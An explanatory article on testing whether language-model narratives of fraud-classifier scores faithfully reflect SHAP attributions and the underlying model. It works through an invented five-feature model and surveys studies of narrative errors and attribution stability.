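# Testing whether explanations of fraud-detection models are faithful

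## Fraud scores, feature attributions and written explanations

Banks and payment firms use classifiers, statistical models trained on past cases, to estimate how likely it is that a transaction or account is fraudulent. Cases with high estimates go to human analysts, who decide how to handle them. Some firms now have a large language model write a short explanation of why the system flagged each case, so that analysts don't have to work through a table of numbers. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives match what drove the classifier's estimate. A well-written explanation may still be unfaithful, and an analyst cannot tell by reading it.

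### From a payment to an alert

In an invented example, a customer's account sends an unusually large sum late one evening to someone it has never paid before. The instruction comes from a phone that the customer's bank has not seen on this account, and that bank's records give the receiving bank a high-risk code. Software turns these facts into features, the inputs to the classifier. A feature may be a number, such as the customer's average spending over the past week, or a yes/no answer, such as whether the device is new.

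Payment law requires much the same information. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out when a payment provider may skip the extra identity check on a low-risk remote payment. Among other conditions, the provider's real-time analysis must have found no abnormal spending by the payer, no unusual information about the payer's device and no high-risk location of the payee. The provider must also combine several risk factors into one score for each transaction. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, the factors that transaction monitoring must consider include the amount of each payment.

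The classifier turns the features into a fraud score, its estimated probability that the case is fraudulent. Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, note that the industry commonly uses tree-based models such as XGBoost because they are accurate and quick enough to score large volumes of payments. These models add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Fraud is rare in their training data. In the simulated payments that Dou and Cao used, 1,792 of 201,295 transactions (0.89%) were fraudulent.

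The bank then sets a threshold, and any case whose fraud score passes it becomes an alert and goes to an analyst. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also sends more honest payments for review, which takes up analysts' time. The invented payment has a fraud score of 0.881 and the threshold is 0.5, so it becomes an alert. At this point the analyst knows that the score is high but not why.

### What an attribution measures

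An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature raised or lowered one score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the usual software for producing attributions. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output across cases, and adds a case's features one by one until it reaches the model's output for that case. Each feature's attribution is the change in output when that feature is added.

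The order makes a difference. A new device may raise the score a great deal if it comes in first, and hardly at all if another warning sign has already done the same work. SHAP therefore averages each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could come in. The result is a Shapley value, a quantity from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. (A small model allows the calculation by hand.) The attributions then satisfy a simple equation:

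model output = base value + attribution of feature 1 + attribution of feature 2 + … + attribution of the last feature

Most classifiers cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so substitute values, called the reference, stand in for the features that have not yet been added. An attribution always explains why the output for a given input differs from what it would be with the reference values.

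The explanation of a fraud score can change depending on which payments are used for comparison. Dou and Cao had a language model explain a payment with a fraud score of about 0.93. Without guidance, the model compared the payment with others that scored about as high and named the amount as the strongest signal. When a fixed procedure compared the same payment with similar ones that scored 0.38 on average, the main source of the gap was the customer's average spending over one day and seven days. The amount had raised the scores on both sides, so it explained little of the difference. Neither explanation is wrong, but they answer different questions, and an analyst has to guess which one is being answered if the explanation leaves out the comparison.

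Readers also misread the scale of the numbers. Dou and Cao's fraud scores are probabilities, but their SHAP values are on the model's raw scale, which is log-odds. If the probability of fraud is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5. In the payment just described, the amount had an attribution of +4.53, which means that it multiplied the odds of fraud by about 93, rather than adding 4.53 percentage points to the probability.

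Attributions on the log-odds scale are additive, but the change in probability each one produces depends on where the case starts. An attribution of +3 raises the fraud score from 0.007 to 0.119 if the case starts at log-odds of −5, and from 0.5 to 0.953 if it starts at 0.

### What the narrating model receives

A table of log-odds contributions is hard to read for someone with a queue of alerts. Several recent systems therefore pass the table to a language model, which writes a narrative, the written explanation of one fraud score. *ChequeMark* (2026), a system that detects fraud in business deposits, does this for fraud officers with no training in machine learning. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pipeline for money-mule accounts at the Singapore bank OCBC.

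In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) give the narrating model a prompt that describes the task, the dataset and the SHAP method, and includes the probability that the classifier predicted. The prompt also contains a table of the four features with the largest attributions, whether positive or negative. Each row gives the feature's name, its attribution, its value in this case, its average value in the training data and a short description. The researchers instruct the model to write a story of about ten sentences that conveys the direction of each feature's effect and its rank in importance.

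In this design, the narrating model has no access to the classifier's decision trees and cannot rescore the case with a feature changed. All its information about how the classifier treated the case comes from the prompt, mainly from a few rows of numbers.

The language model also draws on general knowledge, because Ichmoukhamedov and his co-authors instruct it to suggest why each feature might have had its effect. In one example, a classifier predicts whether a football team will win a man-of-the-match award. The narrative correctly reports that two goals raised the probability, then adds that scoring goals is a key factor in a team's performance, which is not in the SHAP table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions assumptions and count them towards plausibility rather than faithfulness. A fraud narrative might similarly add that thieves prefer to act while the account holder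 is asleep, which may well be true but is not evidence about the classifier.

A narrative's named features are those it gives as reasons for the score. The analyst reads the narrative alongside the alert and decides whether to release the payment, block it or investigate further. The named features are the most important part of the narrative for the tester, because the tester can compare them with the classifier's behaviour.

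### Two links between the classifier and the text

Between the classifier and the analyst there are two links, and each can fail on its own.

The link from model to attributions fails when the numbers in the table do not accurately reflect how the classifier works. This can happen, for example, if the software used an unsuitable reference or explained an older version of the model. The narrating model cannot detect such errors from the table, so its explanation will read as smoothly as one based on correct numbers.

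A narrative can fail to match the attribution table it is meant to describe. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) shows a narrative with three such errors. It gave a feature the value 5 where the table had 4, turned a negative effect into a positive one, and swapped two features in the order of importance. Nothing in the text would have alerted a reader without the table to these errors.

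Much of the confusion in this field comes from testing whether the text matches the attributions and then reporting the result as faithfulness in general. He and Martens define a narrative's faithfulness as its alignment with the SHAP explanation, assuming that the explanation is itself faithful to the model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption. This is a reasonable way to limit a study, but a bank cannot take the assumption for granted, because a narrative can agree perfectly with the attributions and still be wrong about the classifier. What these studies measure is better called agreement with the attributions, meaning that the narrative matches them on the features' values, directions and order of importance.

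Dou and Cao ran one check on the feature attributions and another on the written diagnoses. For three payments, they added the base value to the attributions and confirmed that the total matched the classifier's raw output to within a few millionths. After the language model had written its diagnosis, a separate program checked the statements against the recorded evidence, and all 900 runs of the full workflow passed. Both checks are useful but limited. Attributions can add up to the right total and still divide it wrongly among the features. Dou and Cao point out that passing the program's check shows that a diagnosis is consistent with the recorded evidence, not that it is correct in business terms.

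### When the language model makes the decision

Some systems use a language model as the classifier. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, give a language model a description of a transaction, along with similar past transactions and their outcomes. The model returns a risk score from 1 to 5 and a brief reason, and the researchers treat a score of 4 or more as fraud. The reason is a self-explanation, meaning a language model's account of its own decision.

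Tan and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a fraudulent card payment of about $12. Without past cases in the prompt, the model returned a score of 2, and its explanation described the small amount and the Gmail address as signs of an ordinary purchase. With past cases in the prompt, it returned a 4 and described the same two details as signs of fraud. Both explanations are fluent and refer to real details of the payment, but this does not show that those details produced the scores. The second score was more useful, since the payment was fraudulent, but that does not show that the details in its explanation produced it either. Tan and colleagues warn that these rationales may omit relevant factors and should not be read as causal explanations.

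A model does not necessarily give the best account of its own decision. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) explain why in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. A model generates its answer and its explanation separately, and different parts of the input may influence each. The explanation can then hide what drove the answer.

A written explanation is easier to test when a separate classifier produces the fraud score. The tester can compare the text with the classifier's feature attributions, and can also change one feature and score the payment again to see how the result changes. A model's explanation of its own decision comes with no feature attributions, so testing it requires other methods.

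### Faithful and plausible

Tests of faithfulness rely on a distinction from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew on earlier writers to separate two qualities of an explanation that researchers often confused. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A fraud classifier does nothing that resembles human deliberation, so an explanation of its output can be faithful only by matching what drives that output.

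Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. Its training rewards text that resembles a good human explanation, which favors plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. A language model that narrates SHAP values is more likely to produce faithful explanations because it works from the attributions. How much more likely depends on how accurately the attributions reflect the fraud model and how accurately the text reflects the attributions.

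They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it encourages people to rely on it without good reason. The same can happen in fraud work. Suppose a written explanation attributes a high fraud score to a new device. The analyst calls the customer, learns that she bought a phone last week, and releases the payment. If the score was actually high because of the receiving bank's code, the analyst has released the payment without checking what triggered the alert.

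Two rules for testing follow from their argument. The first is that human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility and cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The second is that the true outcome of a case cannot show whether a narrative is faithful, because the narrative is meant to explain the score, not to establish whether a crime took place. If a classifier gives a high score to an honest payment, a narrative that correctly names what raised the score is faithful even though the alert was false.

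Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, for a given model or kind of input, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a case where it departs from the model. They left open how to measure faithfulness and how much is enough, so a bank has to set its own threshold before releasing narratives to its analysts.

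### An invented model with two narratives

A real fraud classifier may have hundreds of features, so nobody can tell by inspection what drove a given score. The model here is invented and small enough that we know in advance what drives its scores. It has five yes/no features, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Feature | Question | Effect on the log-odds of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| D | Is the device new? | +3 if D or P is yes, or both |
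| P | Is the payee new? | shares the +3 with D |
| A | Is the amount unusually large? | +1 |
| R | Does the receiving bank carry a high-risk code? | +3 |
| N | Is it night-time? | 0 |

As a formula:

log-odds = −5 + 3·max(D, P) + A + 3R + 0·N

The term max(D, P) is the larger of the two values, so it equals 1 if either answer is yes. A payment with a new device and no other warning sign has log-odds of −2 and a fraud score of 0.119. If the payee is new as well, the score stays at 0.119. Night-time is an input to the model, but its weight is zero. A payment with no warning signs at all has log-odds of −5 and a score of 0.007.

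The payment from the beginning of this section has all five features. Its log-odds are −5 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 2. The fraud score is 1/(1 + e^−2) = 0.881, well over the threshold of 0.5.

Suppose a language model has written two narratives for this alert. The night-time narrative reads: "An unusually large payment was sent at night from a new device." Its named features are A, N and D. The bank-code narrative reads: "The receiving bank carries a high-risk code, the device is new and so is the payee." Its named features are R, D and P.

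Every detail in both narratives is true of the payment, so an analyst who can see the alert but not the formula can only judge which one sounds better.

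## How a sensible explanation can be false

The night-time narrative describes the invented payment accurately but gives the wrong reason for its fraud score. Night-time has no weight in the classifier, so the same payment at noon would have scored just as high. The narrative also omits the receiving bank's high-risk code, one of the main reasons for the score.

A narrative that names a feature makes two claims, one about the payment (it took place at night) and one about the classifier (night-time raised the score). The transaction record can settle only the first, because it contains no information about how the classifier works. A bank that checks its narratives against the record will therefore approve the night-time narrative whether or not night-time raised the score.

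A narrative can sound sensible but be false because the language model relies on general knowledge instead of the attributions, or makes up a reason when the attributions provide none. It may also cite evidence that does not exist or add a motive that no feature records. The classifier itself may depend on a quirk of its training data, in which case an accurate explanation sounds irrelevant.

### General knowledge overrides the attributions

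The best measurements come from outside fraud detection. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about loan applicants, employees, students and law school applicants. For each of four public datasets, they trained a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) and sampled 100 people it had classified unfavourably. The prompt contained the person's profile, the predicted probability, the decision threshold and the three features with the largest SHAP values. For many features, it also included the average or usual values among people who received the favourable decision.

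The researchers wanted to know whether narratives were equally accurate for different social groups. Each language model therefore wrote them with protected attributes such as sex and age disclosed, withheld or swapped for another value. The classifiers never used these attributes. A separate language model then extracted what each narrative had stated, so that the researchers could compare it with the prompt. These are the results for the 2,000 narratives with the attributes disclosed:

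| Language model | Feature values correct | Directions correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

All five models were good at copying feature values, but the two smallest were much worse at reporting whether a feature had counted for or against the person. In 86% of all direction errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them, which Van den Bulck and colleagues call a plausible falsehood. The two smallest models did this with 51–59% of favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

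The German Credit data record loan applications from the 1970s. In this dataset, having no checking account, no or unknown savings, or a "critical" credit history sounds like a bad sign, but the attributions for these three values were favourable. They account for 43% of the direction errors on the dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80–94% of cases.

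These values may look odd partly because of the data. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit*, a corrected release of the same data, the widely used version has severe errors in its coding information. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite that older version, so "critical" may be the wrong label for some applicants. Even so, the prompt stated that the feature had lowered the predicted risk, and a faithful narrative would have reported this whether or not the label was correct.

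In a clearer case, a classifier used survey data on employees in Saudi Arabia to predict who would leave their job. It treated one to five years of work experience as favourable in every sampled case that had it. GPT-4o mini described this experience as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That is a reasonable view of employees in general, but this classifier did not treat them that way.

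Such errors affect some groups more than others. Of the women in the sample, 53% had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men, so GPT-4o mini gave the correct direction for the most important feature to only 37% of women but 70% of men. The difference came from the experience value, not from a prejudice about the group. In a parallel comparison by age, relabelling young employees as older barely changed the accuracy of their narratives (34% to 32%). There were 19 significant disparities in faithfulness, none of them in narratives by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. In fraud detection, a language model that treats night-time as suspicious would give more wrong explanations to people who work night shifts.

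Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had earlier induced the same error deliberately. They reversed both the order of importance and the sign of every attribution in the prompt, so that a table might imply that scoring goals had hurt a football team's chances of an award. The four language models, all from 2024, gave the original direction instead of the reversed one for 15–31% of the features. With unaltered tables, they got fewer than 4% of directions wrong. They reported about 98% of feature values correctly in both cases.

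A language model that handles ordinary tables well may fail on surprising ones. A bank that tests its narratives only on typical alerts will underestimate how often the model fails.

None of these figures comes from fraud data, and the best models made few direction errors. However, a bank may not be able to use the best models. OCBC runs its language models on its own hardware so that customer data never leave the bank, and in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, the smaller models that an institution can host itself were less faithful.

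### A missing reason invites an invented one

Sometimes the attributions contain no reason for the decision. In 33% of the student cases, all three features in the table pushed towards passing, yet the classifier's estimated probability of failure still reached the threshold of 0.1. This can happen because attributions measure how far the features moved the output from its base value, not from the threshold, and because features outside the top three also affect the output. Explaining these cases faithfully would have required stating that the main factors were in the student's favour and that the estimate was still high enough to trigger the decision.

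The two Mistral models instead described good signs as risks. Students who had never failed a class were told they had "faced challenges in the past". Students in poor health were more often in this position than others (44% against 25%). Even when the prompt left out health, Mistral Large got only 83% of directions right for them, compared with 92% for students in good health. For Ministral 14B, the figures were 56% and 75%.

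Fraud systems can have much lower thresholds. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system, tested on simulated data, that screens instant euro payments for money laundering. The threshold that minimised its expected costs was about 0.0004. At that level, a payment may trigger an alert even if little about it looks suspicious, and the language model will still be prompted to explain the alert.

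Another error in the student narratives is much like the night-time narrative. The researchers told GPT-4o mini in the prompt that the classifier had not used the student's health. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 27.9% of its narratives for students in poor health, compared with 1.8% for the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome. Health could not have affected this classifier's output, though poor health may well affect a student's grades. When the researchers changed only a healthy student's health label to bad, the share of narratives that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%.

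GPT-4o mini also changed facts to fit the decision. In the Saudi data, it told employees with outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers", which it described as a possible sign of low confidence. It made this error in 6 of 38 cases with the protected attributes disclosed and in 20 of 38 with them withheld. Checking the explanation against the employee's recorded answer would catch the error.

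### Evidence that does not exist

Ordinary software can also produce false claims about evidence. Abolfadl's system drafts passages for suspicious-activity reports, which banks file with the authorities. It builds them from counterfactuals, here meaning changes that would bring a payment's score below the threshold. Some counterfactuals identify specific payments, such as two earlier transfers without which there would have been no alert. Others change an aggregate indicator and don't identify any payment.

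The software used the same sentence template for counterfactuals about payments and counterfactuals about aggregate indicators. For an aggregate indicator, it produced "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)", followed by an empty list of payments. An investigator would take this to mean that the system had found transactional evidence. The text was meant for a regulatory filing.

Abolfadl repaired the generator by giving each type of counterfactual its own wording. For an aggregate indicator, the text now states that the indicator does not refer to any identified transaction and does not by itself identify conduct to report. This repair is reliable because the program can distinguish the types it receives. A bank cannot correct a language model's free text this way.

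Abolfadl considers the failure to be characteristic of automated report writing, but the evidence is a single case in a system that has run only on simulated payments, so it does not show how often the problem occurs elsewhere. *SCAFDS* (2026), a proposal for detecting fraud between banks, makes the broader criticism that earlier language-model systems for suspicious-activity reports do not tie each statement to a specific output of the detection model.

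Language models also make up numbers, including when they explain real alerts. At OCBC, Zhang and colleagues asked evaluators to rate narratives that three language models wrote for 20 confirmed money-mule alerts. The models averaged 4.20, 3.65 and 2.55 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Exaggerated SHAP values were among the most common errors, and some were ten times too large. The ratings combine several kinds of error, so they do not measure how often the models invented evidence.

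### Adding a motive or a crime pattern

A narrative can also go beyond its evidence even when all its numbers are correct. One of the two OCBC narratives that Zhang and colleagues reproduce reports a recent surge in transactions, five open accounts and a history of "over 32 years". It then suggests "an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes". The classifier's 280 features cover things such as transactions, customer demographics and links between customers, but none of them records what a customer intends.

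The suggestion may even rest on a misreading, because the 32-year figure could be the customer's age. Across a sample of 400 customers, the feature with the largest average attribution was the number of days since the customer's birth, and 32 would be an unremarkable age. If the figure was an age, the accounts may not be established at all, and the same narrative reports that the customer opened the latest one fairly recently. This is an inference from the published text, not a finding by Zhang and colleagues.

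The system's design makes such additions more likely. The language model is prompted to act as a financial crime analyst and give red flags that explain the score. The evaluators also gave higher marks to narratives that linked the data to a recognised type of mule activity, such as money passing straight through an account. Such links are useful to an investigator, but a high mark means that the pattern fits the customer's data, not that the classifier used it. An analyst confirmed that both published alerts were money-mule cases, but the explanations could still be unfaithful.

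Crime patterns usually combine several facts, and both OCBC narratives describe their factors as suspicious in combination. A SHAP table alone cannot support that claim, because it gives one number for each feature and does not show whether two features had a greater effect together.

In an account takeover, a thief typically logs in from a new device and sends money to a new payee. A narrative might therefore attribute a higher score to the combination of the two. But in the invented model, the second warning sign does not raise the score further once the first is present, so the narrative would be wrong about the model even though it describes a real type of fraud.

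Nobody has counted how often fraud narratives add a motive or a pattern in this way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their narratives occasionally misrepresent the SHAP evidence in plausible-sounding ways, but they do not report how often.

### A classifier that relies on a quirk of its data

In the cases above, the error was in the narrative. But a classifier may also have learned something that makes no sense to a fraud analyst, and then a faithful narrative will make no sense to the analyst either.

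Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, found a quirk in PaySim, a simulated dataset of about 6.4 million mobile money transactions. One feature measured the gap between the amount of a payment and the recorded change in the sender's balance. The gap was below one currency unit in 99.45% of fraudulent transactions but in only 21.3% of legitimate ones. Sharma attributes this difference to how the simulator generates data, since there is no reason why fraud should make the recorded change in balance match the payment more closely.

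With this information, the classifier's average precision, which measures how well its scores rank frauds ahead of legitimate payments, was 0.998 out of 1. Sharma removed the sender's balances as well as the gap feature, because the decision trees could reconstruct the gap from those balances and the amount. Average precision was then 0.7677.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the quirk, because the balances may also contain genuine information about fraud. The classifier must also have combined the matching balances with other features, because about 1.35 million legitimate payments in the dataset have the same match. Even so, a shortcut of this kind can easily dominate the scores.

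Suppose a language model had to explain an alert from the uncorrected classifier. The faithful explanation would be that the sender's balance had fallen by exactly the amount of the payment, which to an analyst is just what happens when someone sends money. A narrative about an unusually large transfer would sound much better, but it would be false if the matching balance had driven the score. Sharma did not generate narratives for this version of the classifier, so the effect on the text is an inference.

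A reviewer who expects narratives to make sense will probably reject a faithful one that sounds irrelevant and ask for another, which would hide a defect in the classifier from the bank. When a narrative sounds irrelevant, the bank should examine the classifier before rewriting the text.

The bank-code narrative for the invented payment has a mild version of this problem. All three features it names affect the score, but an administrative code sounds less like a sign of fraud than a large payment late at night.

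### What a check against the record would catch

The transaction record is useful against some of these errors, but not against the most common one in the measured data.

| Source of the error | Evidence so far | Would the record reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge overrides the attributions | Measured on credit, employment and education data | No, if the narrative changes only the direction |
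| The language model invents a reason | Measured on employment and education data | Only if the narrative also changes a fact |
| The text cites evidence that does not exist | One case from Abolfadl; accuracy ratings for 20 alerts from Zhang and colleagues | Invented payments yes, invented SHAP values no |
| The text adds a motive or crime pattern | Examples from Zhang and colleagues | No, because the record contains no motives |
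| The classifier relies on a quirk of its data | Sharma measured the quirk but generated no narratives from it | No |

GPT-4o mini's narratives stated 95.5% of feature values correctly but gave the wrong direction for 29% of the most important features. A reviewer who checked only the feature values might have approved the system.

To find those errors, the reviewer needs the attributions as well as the record, and the attributions must themselves be right.

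## Checking the attributions before anything is written

A tester should check the attributions before the language model writes anything. That requires knowing how the software calculates them, what it compares the payment with, and whether a second calculation would give the same answer.

### The Shapley calculation

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the standard formula for the Shapley value of feature i:

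φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and S is a set of features that does not include i. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the payment's own values and all the others have reference values. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The sum is over every such S.

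The invented payment has five "yes" answers and log-odds of 2. If the reference is a payment with no warning signs, the base value is −5, and the attributions have to add up to the difference, which is 7.

The bank code (R) always adds 3, the large amount (A) always adds 1 and night-time (N) always adds nothing, so those are their attributions. The new device (D) adds 3 if the new payee (P) is not yet in the set, and nothing if it is. D can join eight sets without P: the empty set, three sets of one feature, three of two and one of three. Their shares add up to 1/5 + 3/20 + 3/30 + 1/20 = 1/2, so the attribution of D is half of 3, or 1.5. The same calculation gives 1.5 for P.

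The results change if the reference payment already has a high-risk bank code:

| | Reference with no warning signs | Reference with only the bank code |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −5 | −2 |
| R (bank code) | +3 | 0 |
| D (new device) | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| P (new payee) | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| A (large amount) | +1 | +1 |
| N (night-time) | 0 | 0 |
| Model output | 2 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. The left column explains why the payment scored higher than one with no warning signs, and the right column explains why it scored higher than an otherwise ordinary payment to a bank with the same code. The code cannot explain the second difference because both payments have it.

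The narrative must therefore include the comparison. "Compared with a payment with no warning signs, the receiving bank's code raised the score most" is true of the invented model, but without the opening phrase it would be false for the right-hand column.

### Fixed, marginal and conditional references

A fixed reference uses one set of stand-in values, like the two in the table. It takes little compute, because the software scores each set of features only once, but the attributions depend heavily on the values chosen. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that tabular data rarely offer a neutral choice. Even an average is not neutral for a yes/no feature, which never takes its average value. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own test, which replaced features with their training averages although 43 of the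 47 were yes/no indicators.

A marginal reference draws the missing values from real past payments and averages the resulting outputs. It ignores any correlation between the missing features and those already in the set. The classifier may therefore score combinations that never occur, such as a customer whose spending today exceeds her spending for the whole week. Its output for these may be arbitrary, because its training data contained nothing similar. A fixed reference can also create impossible combinations.

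A conditional reference draws the missing values only from past payments that match the features already in the set, which keeps the combinations realistic. But it is hard to estimate with many features, and it can attribute importance to a feature the classifier never uses.

Suppose that half of the past payments in the reference went to a bank with a high-risk code, that these were the only payments made at night, and that the other features varied independently. With a marginal reference, R has an attribution of 1.5 and N has 0. With a conditional reference, R and N get 0.75 each, because knowing whether a payment was made at night reveals whether the bank code was high-risk. The table would then partly support the night-time narrative, although the payment would still score 0.881 at noon.

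The conditional attributions correctly measure what each feature reveals about the score, given how features occur together in the data. But the statement that night-time raised the score is a claim about the classifier, so a bank should base it on attributions that use a marginal or fixed reference. These always give 0 to a feature that the classifier ignores. They can also produce impossible combinations of feature values, so the tester should look at a sample of the inputs that the software generates. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who compared eight Shapley variants at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, likewise describe conditional attributions as reflecting correlations in the data rather than the model's behaviour.

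D and P, by contrast, share credit because of the term max(D, P) in the formula, and they would still share it if new devices and new payees never occurred together in the data.

### Comparing a payment with frauds or with honest payments

A bank must also decide which past payments belong in the reference. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of this choice on the IEEE-CIS data, a public set of card transactions. They explained one fraudulent transaction under several models, first with only normal transactions as the reference and then with only frauds. The explanations for naive Bayes, logistic regression and a single decision tree were fairly consistent. Those for random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks were more sensitive to the change, which matters because fraud teams commonly use boosted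 trees. Because the comparison covers a single transaction, it shows that the reference can matter but not how often.

In the invented model, with a marginal reference, the attribution of R is 3 multiplied by the share of reference payments that lack the high-risk code. Suppose that 2% of honest payments and 80% of frauds have the code, while 5% of honest payments and 30% of frauds are unusually large. With honest payments as the reference, the attributions are 2.94 for R and 0.95 for A. With frauds as the reference, they are 0.6 for R and 0.7 for A, so the amount ranks above the bank code.

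An analyst who asks why the system flagged a payment usually wants to know how that payment differs from ordinary ones. A fraud-only reference shows how it differs from other frauds. This may help an investigator classify the case, but it is a poor basis for an unqualified list of reasons.

### Do the attributions add up to the score?

Once the bank has chosen a reference, the check that takes the least work is to add the attributions to the base value and compare the total with the classifier's raw output, as Dou and Cao did. A mismatch may mean that the software explained an old version of the classifier, or that someone compared log-odds with a probability.

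A match is weak evidence, because a table that gives 3 to night-time and 0 to the bank code also adds up to 7. Some methods guarantee the right total however poor the individual estimates are. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, fits the attributions to the model's results on a sample of feature sets and constrains them to add up to the output.

A tester can learn more by running the bank's software on a model whose correct attributions are already known. For the invented payment and a reference with no warning signs, the software should return 3, 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0. This test will expose a wrong reference or scale, but it doesn't guarantee good estimates for a model with hundreds of features.

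### Do repeated runs agree?

The invented model has 32 possible sets of features, few enough to try them all. The OCBC classifier has 280 features and therefore more than 10⁸⁴ possible sets. With that many, methods that work with any model have to sample the sets, and different samples can produce different attributions.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations vary with the choice of reference rows. They explained the same case from the same model five times, each time with a different random draw of 100 reference rows. In one example, a credit classifier refused a loan with high confidence. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in another.

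The consistency of the top-ranked feature varied greatly between datasets. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. On each of two much smaller datasets, the same feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

The result also depends on how the tester measures agreement. Hwang and colleagues compared the differences between runs with benchmarks from randomly generated attributions and rankings. Practically no pair of runs exceeded the benchmark for overall distance between attributions, but up to 49% of pairs exceeded the one for which features made the top three. A small change in the numbers can reorder attributions that are close together. Narratives name a few features and rank them, so a tester should compare the top features and their order as well as the size of the numbers.

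Explanations were generally more stable for cases with very high or very low scores, but on the Give Me Some Credit data these confident cases were sometimes less stable than the others, so a confident score does not guarantee a stable explanation.

Runs can be made to agree without becoming more accurate. One common shortcut uses a clustering method called K-means to condense the reference data into a small number of typical rows. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on the same borrower data, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full reference data by more than the benchmark in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for randomly drawn rows. The condensed rows are a different reference from the full data, so the software consistently calculated a different quantity.

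Banks that use tree-based classifiers can avoid much of the sampling by using TreeExplainer, SHAP's method for trees, which calculates Shapley values exactly for a given reference. The tester still needs to know which reference TreeExplainer used and whether that reference was a sample. If two features keep swapping ranks, the narrative should describe them as contributing about equally instead of ranking them.

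### Do retrained models agree?

Banks retrain their classifiers, and two training runs on the same data can produce models that are equally accurate but work differently. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on data from 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models' accuracy was nearly identical. For each model, they ranked 79 features by the total size of their SHAP values across all accounts.

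The highest and lowest ranks hardly changed across the 100 models. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, and an eight-month payment delay in April 2005 ranked last in all 100. Ranks in the middle were much less stable. For example, a feature recording the use of revolving credit in August 2005 had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

Even features near the top changed rank enough to affect a narrative. The amount paid in September 2005 ranked third or fourth in 78 models and between fifth and seventh in the other 22. If a bank passed only the top four features to a language model, it would leave this one out after about one retraining in five. Lin and Wang conclude that a bank should look more closely at a highly ranked but unstable feature before using it in explanations to customers.

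They also report a Kendall's W of 0.9775. This statistic runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the rankings are identical. It covers all 79 features, including many that always rank near the bottom, so a value this close to 1 does not rule out large changes in a single feature's rank, such as the feature with 25 different ranks. The study covers only one dataset and one type of model. Its ranks describe whole portfolios, whereas a narrative explains one case, whose ranking may be less stable.

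A high W may not measure whether explanations stay stable after retraining. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, report a W of 0.9912 for an XGBoost model on the IEEE-CIS data and 0.4962 for an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. They call the XGBoost explanations suitable for regulatory documentation. They obtained these figures by ranking the features on 30 random samples of 200 transactions each, without retraining either model. The figures therefore show how much the overall ranking depends on which transactions are sampled. A bank that wants to know how the ranking will change after its next model update has to retrain the model and compare the rankings.

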